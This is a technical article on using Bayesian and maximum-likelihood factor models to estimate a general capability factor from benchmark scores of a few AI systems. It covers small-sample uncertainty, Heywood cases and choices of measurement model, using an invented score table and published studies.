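# Estimating a general capability factor from few AI systems with Bayesian factor models

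## What a general capability factor is and why few systems make it hard to estimate

A general capability factor is an unobserved number for each AI system that explains why systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The idea comes from psychology, where Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people's results on different mental tests correlate positively and proposed a single general factor behind them. AI systems show the same pattern. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used public leaderboard scores on twelve benchmarks for 96 frontier configurations, each of which is one system at one reasoning setting. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the mean correlation was 0.79.

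A single benchmark is a poor measure of capability. Test questions leak into training data, annotators mislabel answers, and a trivial change of wording can shift a score. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compares a benchmark to one survey question, which has its own errors but shares some signal with other questions about the same thing. A factor model estimates this shared signal from many benchmarks at once.

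To do so it needs systems to compare, and these are often scarce. Zhu began with 548 configurations, but only 96 had a score on all twelve benchmarks, because far fewer had results on the benchmarks that imitate paid professional work. The closest earlier study that Zhu found compared ten systems. A laboratory that wants to set its own new system beside a few rivals may have a score table like this invented one, in per cent:

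| System | Maths | Science | Coding | Terminal use | Long documents | Instructions | Recall | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 51 | 38 | 22 | 55 | 61 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 58 | 35 | 30 | 52 | 70 | 44 | 33 |
| C | 61 | 60 | 52 | 35 | 66 | 68 | 42 | 45 |
| D | 66 | 71 | 50 | 48 | 63 | 77 | 52 | 43 |
| E | 78 | 74 | 67 | 52 | 74 | 75 | 58 | 60 |
| F | 84 | 82 | 69 | 61 | 79 | 83 | 55 | 64 |

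System F beats system A in every column, by between 15 and 42 points. The order of neighbouring systems sometimes changes from column to column. B is ahead of A in maths but behind it in coding, and E has better recall than F. To capture both patterns, a factor model splits the table into a part shared by all eight columns and a part specific to each column.

### The one-factor model

For system *i* and benchmark *j* the model is

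yᵢⱼ = νⱼ + λⱼηᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is the score of system *i* on benchmark *j*, and the intercept νⱼ is the expected score of a system of average capability. The general capability factor is ηᵢ, and a system's factor score is the estimate of its ηᵢ. The loading λⱼ is how much the expected score on benchmark *j* rises when capability rises by one unit. The residual εᵢⱼ is the rest of the score, and its variance across systems is θⱼ. It includes luck with the particular questions and any lasting traits that raise scores on this benchmark but not the others, such as familiarity with one programming language.

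Capability has no natural unit, so the analyst must choose one. Analysts usually give η a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across systems, and make the loadings positive so that a higher η means a more capable system. If the analyst also rescales each benchmark to a variance of 1, then λⱼ² + θⱼ = 1, so a loading of 0.9 implies a residual variance of 0.19. The six maths scores in the table have a standard deviation of about 16 points, so a standardised loading of 0.9 would mean that the expected maths score rises by about 14 points per unit of capability.

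The model assumes that residuals on different benchmarks are unrelated to each other and to η. Two benchmarks can then correlate only through the factor. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021), in *Factor Analysis, Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis, Variational Inference, and Variational Autoencoder*, derive the covariance matrix that follows, and Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, use the same form for AI systems:

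Σ = ΛΛ′ + Θ

Λ is the column of loadings, Λ′ is the same numbers written as a row, and Θ is a matrix with the residual variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In standardised units, the correlation between benchmarks *j* and *k* is therefore λⱼλₖ. With eight benchmarks, the model has to reproduce 28 pairwise correlations from eight loadings, so it can fail to fit the data.

The same rule can be used in reverse to calculate loadings from correlations. If three benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their correlations are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, and the square of the first loading is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81. With real data, the analyst has only estimates of the three correlations, and any error in them carries over into the loading. If the estimated ratio is above 1, the residual variance is negative, which is called a Heywood case.

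Analysts fit equations of this kind in two ways. In exploratory factor analysis (EFA), every benchmark may load on every factor, and the analyst then examines how many factors the data support and what they seem to represent. In confirmatory factor analysis (CFA), the analyst fixes some loadings at zero beforehand, based on a hypothesis about which benchmarks measure which factor. A single-factor CFA fixes no loadings at zero, and its hypothesis is that there are no further factors and no leftover correlation between particular benchmarks. A structural equation model (SEM) adds relations between factors and other variables, such as the dependence of capability on system size.

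### The sample is the set of systems

The sample size in a factor model is the number of AI systems, whereas in most AI evaluation it is the number of test questions. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes a benchmark's raw data as a grid with one row per system and one column per question, and gives the example of 100 systems answering 1,000 questions. Adding questions makes each system's average score more precise. If a system gets 60% right, the standard error is about 4.9 percentage points with 100 questions and about 0.5 with 10,000. But a loading describes how scores differ between systems, so with six systems there are only six cases from which to estimate it, however long the tests are.

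In the invented table, maths and recall correlate at 0.90, but with only six systems the 95% interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.99. This interval is calculated with Fisher's z transformation, which turns a correlation into a quantity with a roughly normal distribution. Here z = artanh(0.90) = 1.47. Its standard error is 1/√(n − 3), as given in the SAS statistics manual page *The CORR Procedure*, which is 0.58 for six systems. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives limits of 0.34 and 2.60, and tanh converts these back into correlations.

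The same observed correlation has an interval of about 0.80 to 0.95 with 29 systems, and 0.88 to 0.91 with 591. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied 29 systems and dropped some of the available tasks to limit the number of parameters. Ilić and Gignac, whose work Kearns summarises, studied 591.

With six systems, one score can change a correlation a lot. If system F had scored 45 on recall instead of 55, the correlation between maths and recall would be 0.61.

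Longer tests help a little because they reduce question noise in the residuals. This raises the observed correlations, and high correlations have narrower intervals. But even an observed correlation of 0.97 across six systems has an interval that reaches down to about 0.74.

Fisher's interval also assumes that the systems are independent draws from one population, which is not true of most score tables. Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base systems. Treating them as independent overstates precision and biases the result towards the largest families. Zhu's rows have a similar problem, since one system can appear at several reasoning settings. If two of the six rows above were the same system at two settings, the table would hold closer to five systems' worth of information.

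Kearns questions whether AI systems form a population at all. Companies may release only the systems that did well in internal tests, and the field changes so fast that this year's systems may not resemble last year's. So when the model sets the average capability to 0 and the variance to 1, it is unclear which systems that average covers. For a few frontier systems chosen because they are the newest, the interval above is probably too narrow.

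### Six systems against eight benchmarks

There is a second cost, and it appears as soon as benchmarks outnumber systems. Most software fits a factor model by maximum likelihood, which looks for the parameter values under which the observed scores would be most probable. In practice the program compares the covariance matrix of the sample, S, with the covariance matrix that the model implies, Σ. For *p* benchmarks the quantity to minimise, as Deng, Yang and Marcoulides (2018), in *Structural Equation Modeling With Many Variables*, write it, is

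F = tr(SΣ⁻¹) − log|SΣ⁻¹| − p

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal and the bars stand for its determinant. F is zero when the model reproduces S exactly. The usual test of fit takes the smallest F that the model can reach, scales it by the sample size and compares the result with a chi-square distribution. In effect it asks how much worse the factor model does than an unrestricted model, one that may set Σ equal to S.

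This comparison cannot be computed with six systems and eight benchmarks. Subtracting each benchmark's mean from its column makes the six deviations add up to zero, so any five rows determine the sixth. The matrix S is eight by eight, but its rank, the number of independent directions in which the data vary, is at most five. Its determinant is therefore zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Hasegawa, Tamura and Okada (2026), in *Covariance-Based Structural Equation Modeling in Small-Sample Settings with p>n*, conclude that likelihood-based tests, including the chi-square test, do not apply in such settings. No correction to the test fixes this, because the unrestricted model has 36 variances and covariances to estimate and the data vary in at most five directions.

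The one-factor model may still have a solution, because it has far fewer parameters to estimate, only eight loadings and eight residual variances. *Computation of the Maximum Likelihood estimator in low-rank Factor Analysis* (2018) shows that the likelihood can stay bounded with a rank-deficient S if the number of factors is small enough. The number of factors must be less than k − 1, where k is the smallest number of benchmarks in any combination that does not vary in the sample. For a typical table of six systems and eight benchmarks, k is six, so one factor easily meets the condition. A program may well print loadings for the table above, but it cannot provide the standard check on whether one factor was the right model.

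*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) treats more than 100 systems as the requirement for a valid factor analysis, and uses 156. Deng and colleagues found that recommended minimums for exploratory work range from 100 to over 1,000 cases, or from 1.2 to 10 cases per variable. Another rule, for SEM, is at least five cases per free parameter, which would mean 80 systems for the 16 parameters here. Deng and colleagues consider all these rules ad hoc because they rest on small simulations, but six systems on eight benchmarks, or 0.75 systems per benchmark, fall below every one of them.

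However, the same review cites De Winter and colleagues, who showed that the number of cases can be much smaller than the number of variables if the loadings are high and each factor has many indicators. AI benchmarks tend to have high loadings (all ten were above 0.76 in the analysis of 156 systems), so there is some hope that a tiny score table is enough to recover the broad pattern. But this finding is about recovering factors, which Deng and colleagues distinguish from testing a model or putting accurate error bars on its parameters. An evaluator needs those error bars to say that one system is more capable than another.

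### How precisely a system can be placed

Suppose for a moment that the analyst knows the loadings and residual variances exactly. Ghojogh and colleagues give the distribution of the factor for one system once its scores are in. For a single factor their matrix expression for its variance, 1 − Λ′(ΛΛ′ + Θ)⁻¹Λ, reduces to

Var(ηᵢ | scores) = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ λⱼ²/θⱼ)

where Σⱼ now means a sum over the benchmarks. Each benchmark contributes its squared loading divided by its residual variance, a ratio of signal to noise. The 1 in the denominator is what the model assumes before it has any scores: a variance of 1.

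If four benchmarks each have λ = 0.9 and θ = 0.19, the ratio λ²/θ is 0.81/0.19 = 4.26 for each and 17.05 for all four. The variance of a system's estimated capability is then 1/(1 + 17.05) = 0.055, and the standard deviation is about 0.24. A system that scores one standard deviation above average on all four has an estimated capability of 1.05, with a 95% range of about 0.59 to 1.51. Four more benchmarks of the same quality would reduce the standard deviation to 0.17. Comparing two systems is harder than estimating the capability of one, because both estimates are uncertain. With four benchmarks, the difference between two factor scores has a standard deviation of 0.33, so a gap of half a unit could easily be noise.

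That is respectable precision for four tests, but the formula would give 0.24 whether the table had six systems or six thousand, because it treats the loadings as known. With six systems, uncertainty about the loadings is the larger part of the problem. If the true loadings were 0.7 and the residual variances 0.51, the standard deviation would be 0.45, nearly double. Loadings of 0.9 imply correlations of 0.81 between benchmarks, and loadings of 0.7 imply 0.49. An observed correlation of 0.81 across six systems has a Fisher interval from about 0 to 0.98, so an analyst could not distinguish the two cases using any single pair of benchmarks. An analyst who estimates the loadings from six systems and then treats them as known in the formula will report more precision than the data support.

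### Priors, posteriors and sampling

Bayesian estimation treats the loadings as uncertain. The analyst first chooses a prior, a probability distribution for each unknown that expresses which values are plausible before seeing the data. The analyst then uses Bayes' rule to reweight each possible value by how well it predicts the observed scores. This gives the posterior, the distribution of plausible values given both the prior and the data. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability.

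For example, suppose the analyst, going by earlier leaderboards, expects the correlation between maths and recall to be near 0.79, with a 95% probability that it lies between 0.45 and 0.93. On Fisher's scale, this is a normal prior with mean 1.07 and standard deviation 0.3. The six systems give an estimate of 1.47 with standard error 0.58. Combining the two normal distributions means averaging their means, each weighted by one over its variance (11.1 for the prior and 3 for the data). The posterior mean corresponds to a correlation of 0.82, with a 95% credible interval from about 0.56 to 0.93. The interval from the data alone was 0.33 to 0.99.

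A full factor model rarely allows such a neat calculation. For the table above, the model has 30 unknowns that depend on one another: eight intercepts, eight loadings, eight residual variances and six factor scores. Analysts therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms that move step by step through possible combinations of values, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Thousands of steps produce a long list of draws, each containing a value for each of the 30 unknowns. The middle 95% of the draws for system F's factor score is its credible interval. Because the loadings vary between draws, this interval includes uncertainty about them, which the factor score formula leaves out.

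Burnell and colleagues ran a Bayesian factor analysis alongside their conventional one, reasoning that Bayesian methods cope much better with small samples. Deng and colleagues agree that Bayesian methods have beaten maximum likelihood in small-sample studies, but note that those studies used informative priors, meaning priors narrow enough to affect the result. With priors meant to carry no information, the evidence does not favour the Bayesian estimates. They add that a sufficiently accurate prior could give satisfactory results with no data at all. In the example just given, the prior has 79% of the weight and the six systems have 21%, so most of the narrowing from 0.33–0.99 to 0.56–0.93 came from what the analyst believed beforehand.

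## How to recognise a Heywood case and find its cause

A Heywood case is a factor solution in which at least one estimated residual variance is zero or negative. *Maximum softly penalised likelihood in factor analysis* (Sterzinger, Kosmidis and Moustaki, 2026) repeats an older distinction between two kinds. In an exact Heywood case, the lowest estimate is zero, which is rare but conceivable. It means that the factor predicts scores on that benchmark perfectly, with no variation left for lucky questions or special training to explain. In an ultra-Heywood case, at least one estimate is negative, which is impossible for a true variance because it is an average of squares.

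### A negative variance from three correlations

Three benchmarks are enough to produce one. Since each correlation is the product of two loadings, multiplying two correlations and dividing by the third leaves one loading squared:

λ₁² = r₁₂r₁₃ / r₂₃

Suppose the correlations are 0.90, 0.90 and 0.75. Then λ₁² = 0.81/0.75 = 1.08, and the residual variance is 1 − 1.08 = −0.08. Real scores can still have these correlations, because the correlation matrix has a positive determinant (0.0325).

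One factor cannot explain these correlations, though. If benchmark 1 measured the factor perfectly, λ₁ would be 1 and the other two loadings would both be 0.90, so r₂₃ would be 0.81. A lower λ₁ would make r₂₃ even higher, so the model can match the observed 0.75 only if λ₁ is above 1. In general, when the correlations are positive, benchmark 1 gets a negative residual variance whenever r₁₂r₁₃ is greater than r₂₃.

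The invented table of six systems contains such a trio. Maths correlates at 0.96 with coding and 0.90 with instruction following, but coding and instruction following correlate at only 0.75. The formula gives maths a squared loading of 1.15. A fit to all eight columns pools 21 trios that include maths, so this trio alone may not cause a Heywood case there, but it is a reason to check for one.

A Heywood case may appear in software output as a negative residual variance, a standardised loading above 1, or a communality (the share of a benchmark's variance that the factors explain) above 1. But when a model has several correlated factors, a loading is a regression weight and can exceed 1 in a valid solution, as SAS's *Heywood Cases and Other Anomalies about Communality Estimates* explains. Burnell and colleagues found a loading of 1.03 for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, on their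 reasoning factor. Its loadings on the other two factors were slightly negative, and its communality comes to about 0.91 once the correlations between factors are included. Burnell and colleagues' Bayesian fit is more worrying because it gave each task a single factor, and one task had a loading of 1.06, which on standardised scores means that the factor explains 112% of that task's variance.

Item response models use an S-shaped curve to relate capability to the chance of a correct answer. They have no residual variance that could become negative, so a Heywood case usually appears as an excessively steep curve instead (Verkuilen and Johnson, 2024, *A Definition of a Heywood Case in Item Response Theory*).

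Programs handle Heywood cases differently. The R package lavaan can return the negative residual variance and leave the analyst to decide what to do. By default, SAS stops when a communality exceeds 1 and sets the number of factors to zero, but the analyst can tell it to cap communalities at 1 or to continue. Minitab sets the residual variance to zero and prints a short note, according to its help page *What is a Heywood case?*. An analyst who copies only the loadings could easily miss the note.

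### Why benchmark scores invite it

With few systems, sampling error alone is enough. Suppose three benchmarks really do measure one factor, each with a loading of 0.9. If an evaluator draws six systems at random, each benchmark has about a 19% chance of a negative residual variance. Two benchmarks in a trio cannot both have one while all the correlations are positive, so the chances nearly add up, and somewhat more than half of all such samples contain a Heywood case. With 29 systems the figure is about 2%. (These probabilities come from the sampling distribution of the partial correlation between benchmarks 2 and 3, with benchmark 1 held constant. It is negative exactly when r₁₂r₁₃ exceeds r₂₃.)

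Adding systems helps much less if one benchmark tracks the factor almost perfectly. If the true loadings are 0.98 for the first benchmark and 0.8 for the other two, the first benchmark's estimated residual variance has a 45% chance of being negative with six systems, 26% with 100 and still over 5% with 591. The true residual variance is only 0.04, so a small error in the estimate is enough to make it negative.

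AI benchmarks can have residual variances close to zero. In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, Federiakin (2025) fitted one factor to six benchmarks and 3,792 systems from a Hugging Face leaderboard. ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, had a loading of 0.997. Its residual variance was 1.017 squared percentage points with a standard error of 0.735, so it was not clearly different from zero even with thousands of systems. The one-factor model fitted poorly, and Federiakin improved it by letting the residuals of particular pairs of benchmarks correlate, one pair at a time. The third such correlation, between ARC and the commonsense test WinoGrande, made ARC's residual variance negative, and Federiakin went back to the previous model.

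Maximum likelihood can make this worse. According to SAS, it gives a high weight to a benchmark with a high communality. This tends to raise the communality, which raises the weight again.

Near-duplicate benchmarks are another cause. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.97, the first one's squared loading is 0.97 × r₁₃/r₂₃, which exceeds 1 once r₁₃ is about 3% larger than r₂₃. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) includes a real example among its correlations for twelve tests. The US and European history tests correlate at 0.97, and WinoGrande correlates at 0.89 with the first and 0.86 with the second. The formula gives US history a squared loading of 1.004, which is a Heywood case, though the excess over 1 is small enough to come from rounding in the published correlations. The two history tests share a format and much of their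 content, and in a one-factor model this extra similarity can only be counted as general capability.

Extra factors create the same weakness inside a larger model. Two benchmarks that have a factor to themselves provide only one correlation, which fixes the product of their loadings but not each loading. A correlation of 0.8 fits loadings of 0.9 and 0.89, but it fits 1.1 and 0.73 just as well. The factor's correlations with other factors can determine the individual loadings, unless those correlations are near zero. Rindskopf calls this empirical underidentification, meaning that the model has a unique solution in theory but the data barely determine it. Correlations close to 1 between factors have the same effect, and AI capabilities tend to be highly correlated.

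In *Heywood you go away!*, Cooperman and Waller (2022) simulated exploratory factor analyses and found that Heywood cases were associated with small samples, poorly defined factors and the extraction of too many factors. A large sample does not rule them out. *Algorithmic jingle jungle*, which compared factor analysis in R and SPSS, simulated data sets of 450 observations each. Switching between versions of the software typically did not change how often Heywood cases occurred, but switching between data structures typically changed the rate by 87 percentage points. The structures prone to Heywood cases had highly correlated factors, low or uneven loadings, or few measures per factor.

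Finally, the model may be wrong. *Testing Negative Error Variances* (Kolenikov and Bollen, 2012) shows that a Heywood case can then exist in the whole population. More data will only make the negative value more certain. But a solution without a Heywood case doesn't prove that the model is correct. In the simulations in *Improper Solutions in Structural Equation Models* (Chen, Bollen and colleagues, 2001), negative or zero variances became less common as more true paths were left out of the measurement part of the model.

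### What happens to the capability estimates

A Heywood case changes what the "general" factor measures. Federiakin gives the standard formula for a factor score, which for one factor and standardised scores reduces to a weighted sum of the system's results. The weight of benchmark *j* is

wⱼ = (λⱼ/θⱼ) / (1 + Σₖ λₖ²/θₖ)

Dividing by θⱼ gives more weight to cleaner benchmarks, which is sensible until θⱼ approaches zero. Take the four benchmarks from the earlier example, each with a loading of 0.9 and a residual variance of 0.19. Now let the first one's residual variance shrink, with its loading rising to match:

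| Residual variance of benchmark 1 | Weight of benchmark 1 | Weight of each other benchmark | Standard deviation of a system's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the general capability factor is the same as the score on benchmark 1. The other three tests don't affect the ranking, and the error bar has zero width. Something close to this happened on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Given the loadings and residual variances in Federiakin's first model, ARC alone supplies almost nine-tenths of the information about a system's position on the factor, and the other five benchmarks supply the rest.

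A negative residual variance gives results that make no sense. For the trio with correlations of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.75, the formula gives benchmark 1 a weight of 2.0 and the other two weights of −0.53 each, so a higher score on either of those two would lower a system's estimated capability. The variance of that estimate would be −0.15, which has no real square root, so the estimate would have no error bar.

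Cooperman and Waller found in simulations that Heywood cases increased the standard errors of the estimated loadings and biased factor score determinacy upwards. Determinacy is the correlation between the factor scores and the factor they estimate, so an evaluator who relies on it will think the scores are more accurate than they are. Sterzinger and colleagues describe this result as an upward bias in the factor scores themselves, but Cooperman and Waller found the bias in determinacy. Chen and colleagues found that parameter estimates were more biased in samples with improper solutions than in other samples.

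### A model that failed with 591 systems

The best-documented Heywood case in AI evaluation had little to do with a shortage of systems. Ilić and Gignac wanted to know whether language models have a structure of abilities like the one psychologists describe in people. They sorted twelve tests into four groups of three:

- Fluid reasoning: HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene), GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and a set of elementary maths questions.
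- Quantitative knowledge: three composites of maths questions.
- Reading and writing: the two history tests and WinoGrande.
- Domain-specific knowledge: three composites covering subjects such as law, medicine and marketing.

Their model was a higher-order CFA. Each group of tests measured its own factor, and a general factor above them accounted for the correlations among the four group factors. Group factor *k* is fₖ = γₖg + ζₖ, where g is the general factor, γₖ is the group factor's loading on it, and ζₖ is the part of the ability that is specific to the group. The Kaiser–Meyer–Olkin index, a routine check of whether the correlations suit factor analysis, was a reassuring 0.93.

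The model nevertheless gave no interpretable solution. For two of the four group factors, the estimated variance of ζₖ was significantly negative. Taken literally, these estimates mean that the general factor explained more than 100% of the variation in those two factors.

Ilić and Gignac reduced a leaderboard of 3,862 entries to three samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 systems, removing near-copies more strictly each time. The fit in their main text uses the 591 systems, and they describe the results from the other two samples as highly similar. Some of the 591 are probably still related, so the effective sample size is smaller. Even so, sampling error is a poor explanation for two significantly negative variances, and a wrong model is more likely.

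In their published correlations, the three fluid reasoning tests correlate on average at 0.55 with each other, but at 0.71 with the reading tests and 0.74 with the knowledge tests. Tests that correlate more strongly with other groups than with each other probably don't measure a separate ability. After correcting the average correlations between groups for the averages within them, fluid reasoning correlates at 0.96 with quantitative knowledge and 1.00 with reading, while those two correlate at 0.81. Applying the trio formula to these three correlations gives fluid reasoning a squared loading of about 1.19 on the general factor. This is much cruder than a full fit, but it makes fluid reasoning a good candidate for one of the two failures.

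HellaSwag seems to be in the wrong group. It correlates at 0.95 with WinoGrande, which Ilić and Gignac counted as reading, and at only 0.45 with the elementary maths questions in its own group. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) found the same pairing in a three-factor analysis of 5,055 systems, where HellaSwag and WinoGrande mainly defined one factor.

After the failure, Ilić and Gignac dropped the hypothesised groups and let every test load freely. A one-factor model fitted badly, and a two-factor model fitted only slightly better. In the two-factor model, the factors correlated at 0.78 and HellaSwag had a loading of 1.07, which Ilić and Gignac took as a sign of instability. They then moved to a bifactor model, in which every test loads directly on the general factor.

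### Finding the cause

An analyst with a negative residual variance should first test whether it is within sampling error of zero. The size of the estimate is a poor guide to this. *Momentary PERMA*, a paper on a well-being questionnaire, reports negative residual variances of −1.73, −0.76 and −0.17. Only −0.76 differed significantly from zero, and −1.73 did not because its standard error was also large. Kolenikov and Bollen compared several tests and found that ordinary standard errors, which assume the model is correct, did worse than the bootstrap, which refits the model to resampled data, and "sandwich" standard errors, which don't assume a correct model.

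With a small score table, this check can attribute almost any negative residual variance to sampling error. In the trio with a residual variance of −0.08, the one-sided p-value is about 0.30 with six systems, and the same correlations would need about 30 systems to reach 0.05. The bootstrap is also weak here, because a random resample of six systems contains only four different ones on average. A non-significant result therefore mostly reflects the size of the table, though a significant one is still informative.

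A positive estimate of residual variance can be suspicious too. SAS points out that a communality should not exceed the test's reliability, the share of its variance that is not measurement noise. If the maths benchmark in the invented table had 100 questions, question noise alone would make up about 9% of its variance across systems (4.9² out of 16²). A residual variance of 0.03 would then be too low, though no program would flag it.

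The next check is to drop one of any pair of near-duplicate benchmarks, or average the two, and refit. In Ilić and Gignac's data, replacing European history with the ethics and law composite lowers the squared loading of US history from 1.004 to 0.93, which suggests that the overlap between the history tests caused the Heywood case. But Sterzinger and colleagues caution that removing a benchmark often only moves the problem to another benchmark. If that happens, the cause is the model or the small sample, and removing more benchmarks until the warning disappears will only hide it.

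If the variance is still negative, the analyst can refit with one factor fewer, or merge two factors that correlate near 1. A positive variance with little loss of fit then suggests that the data could not support the extra factor. If the fit gets much worse, the factor was probably needed and some benchmark may be in the wrong group. The SAS documentation lists both too many and too few factors as possible causes, so removing a factor may not help.

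The last check is to refit the model without each system in turn, because one system trained heavily for a particular benchmark can distort the correlations. In the invented table, no single system explains the Heywood case. The squared loading of maths in its trio with coding and instruction following stays between 1.09 and 1.31 whichever system is left out. But replacing instruction following with long documents lowers it to 0.92. Coding and long documents correlate at 0.99, and office work correlates strongly with both, so these three columns probably share something that a single factor does not capture.

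### Why fixing the variance at zero hides the problem

Setting the negative variance estimate to zero removes the warning and usually lets the program finish. If the true variance is close to zero and the estimate is negative only because of sampling error, this may do little harm to the loadings. It still harms the factor scores, because one benchmark then determines the ranking with an error bar of zero, as in the last row of the table above.

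If the model is wrong, fixing a negative residual variance at zero moves the misfit elsewhere. In the trio with correlations of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.75, benchmark 1 then has a residual variance of zero and a loading of 1. The other two benchmarks must have loadings of 0.90 for the model to match their correlations with benchmark 1. These loadings predict a correlation of 0.81 between the two, but the observed correlation is 0.75. The residual variance is no longer negative, but the misfit remains as an error of 0.06 in a correlation that few readers will check.

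Restricting the program to non-negative variances gives much the same result, since the best permitted value is often zero. Sterzinger and colleagues add that both approaches break the conditions that maximum likelihood theory requires, so the properties of the resulting estimates and tests are hard to evaluate. A prior or penalty that discourages values near zero avoids the boundary, but it too can produce a plausible-looking number even when the model puts benchmarks in the wrong groups.

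## Choosing the measurement model for a small table of scores

The measurement model is the part of a factor model that connects benchmark scores to capability. The analyst must choose how many factors it contains, what scale the scores are on, and whether each data point is a whole benchmark or a single question. Six systems give little evidence for these choices, so the analyst must rely on larger score tables and knowledge of how the benchmarks work.

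### Four arrangements of factors

Suppose the analyst sorts the eight benchmarks in the invented table into three groups: maths, science and recall; coding, terminal use and office work; and long documents and instruction following. Four models could then describe the scores.

- The one-factor model ignores the groups.
- The correlated-factors model gives each group its own factor and lets the three factors correlate. It has no general factor.
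- The higher-order model puts a general factor above the group factors, so general capability affects a score only through them.
- The bifactor model lets every benchmark measure the general factor directly and adds a narrower factor for each group. The narrower factors are uncorrelated with the general factor and with each other.

In symbols, the bifactor model for benchmark *j* in group *k* is

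yᵢⱼ = νⱼ + λⱼgᵢ + κⱼsᵢₖ + εᵢⱼ

where gᵢ is the general capability of system *i*, sᵢₖ is its position on the narrower factor, and κⱼ is the benchmark's loading on that factor. The higher-order model is a special case in which the ratio of κⱼ to λⱼ is the same for every benchmark in a group.

The four models need different numbers of parameters:

| Model | Loadings, factor correlations and residual variances | All unknowns with six systems |
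|---|---|---|
| One factor | 16 | 30 |
| Three correlated factors | 19 | 45 |
| Higher-order, three groups | 19 | 51 |
| Bifactor, three groups | 23 | 55 |

The last column adds eight intercepts and each system's position on each factor. The bifactor count assumes that long documents and instruction following have the same κ, because two benchmarks determine only the product of their loadings on the narrower factor. The score table contains 48 numbers, fewer than the number of unknowns in either the higher-order or the bifactor model. A Bayesian program can still fit those models, but the estimates will then depend heavily on the priors.

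With three groups, no amount of data can distinguish the correlated-factors model from the higher-order one, because three loadings on a general factor can reproduce three correlations exactly, unless that requires a Heywood case. The choice between the two models is therefore about interpretation.

Data could in principle distinguish one factor from three, but only with many systems. Suppose every loading is 0.9 and the group factors correlate at 0.8. Benchmarks in the same group then correlate at 0.81, and benchmarks in different groups at 0.65. On Fisher's scale the gap is 0.36, while the standard error of each correlation with six systems is 0.58. If the two correlations were independent, an analyst would need about 64 systems for this gap to reach 1.96 standard errors. Averaging over several pairs of benchmarks helps to a limited extent, because all the correlations come from the same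 six systems.

In the invented table, the evidence for a second factor comes mostly from just two systems, B and D, which are weak at coding, long documents and office work relative to their other scores. Those three scores form one cluster, and science and terminal use, which correlate at 0.998, form another. Without B and D, the correlation between coding and instruction following rises from 0.75 to 0.95. If B and D came from the same developer, the second "ability" could simply reflect that developer's priorities.

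### What larger tables show

Larger studies disagree on the number of factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the widest set of benchmarks, with 60 systems tested on 44 tasks. The table lists its result alongside those of four studies from earlier sections.

| Study | Systems | Benchmarks | How the number of factors was chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
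| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method, which trades fit against simplicity | Three correlated factors |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eigenvalues above 1 and 85% of variance | Eight uncorrelated factors |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | One factor |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Fit of successive models | General factor and one narrower factor |
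| Hardy and colleagues | 4,287 | 6 | Fit and prediction of held-out answers | General factor and six narrower factors |

Burnell and colleagues found that three factors (comprehension, reasoning and next-word prediction) together explained 82% of the variance. The model fit poorly. Its comparative fit index (CFI), which should be near 1, was 0.70, and its root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which should be below about 0.06 or 0.08, was 0.26. A Bayesian analysis that inferred the number of factors also found three, with largely the same tasks in each. This agreement is reassuring about the method but adds no new evidence about AI systems, because both analyses used the same 29 systems.

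These results are compatible with a general factor but barely determine it. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with next-word prediction, while reasoning and next-word prediction correlated at 0.22. Putting these into the formula for three correlations gives comprehension a squared loading of 0.997 on a higher-order factor. "General capability" would then be almost identical to comprehension, and the solution would be close to a Heywood case. The interval for the 0.22 correlation runs from −0.14 to 0.53, so even its sign is uncertain.

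In the study of 156 systems, a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in ten standard benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac also found a strong general factor, but they needed a more complicated model to fit their data. After a higher-order model failed, they fitted a bifactor model with a general factor, a narrower factor for reading and knowledge, and three correlations between the residuals of similar tests. They included two of these correlations because the tests involved were so highly correlated, and the third because the program's diagnostics suggested it. The model's CFI was 0.984, but part of that good fit reflects adjustments they made after seeing the data.

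Their general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in the average test. They also report an omega hierarchical of 0.94. This is the share of variance in a system's total score that comes from the general factor:

ω_h = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Var(total score)

The general factor's share of the variance in the total score is higher than 65.6% because the parts specific to each test partly cancel out when the scores are added. The published averages for the twelve standardised tests, a mean general loading of 0.81 and a mean correlation of 0.73, suggest a somewhat lower estimate of 94.5/108.1, or about 0.87. By either estimate, a plain average of the twelve tests mostly measures the general factor.

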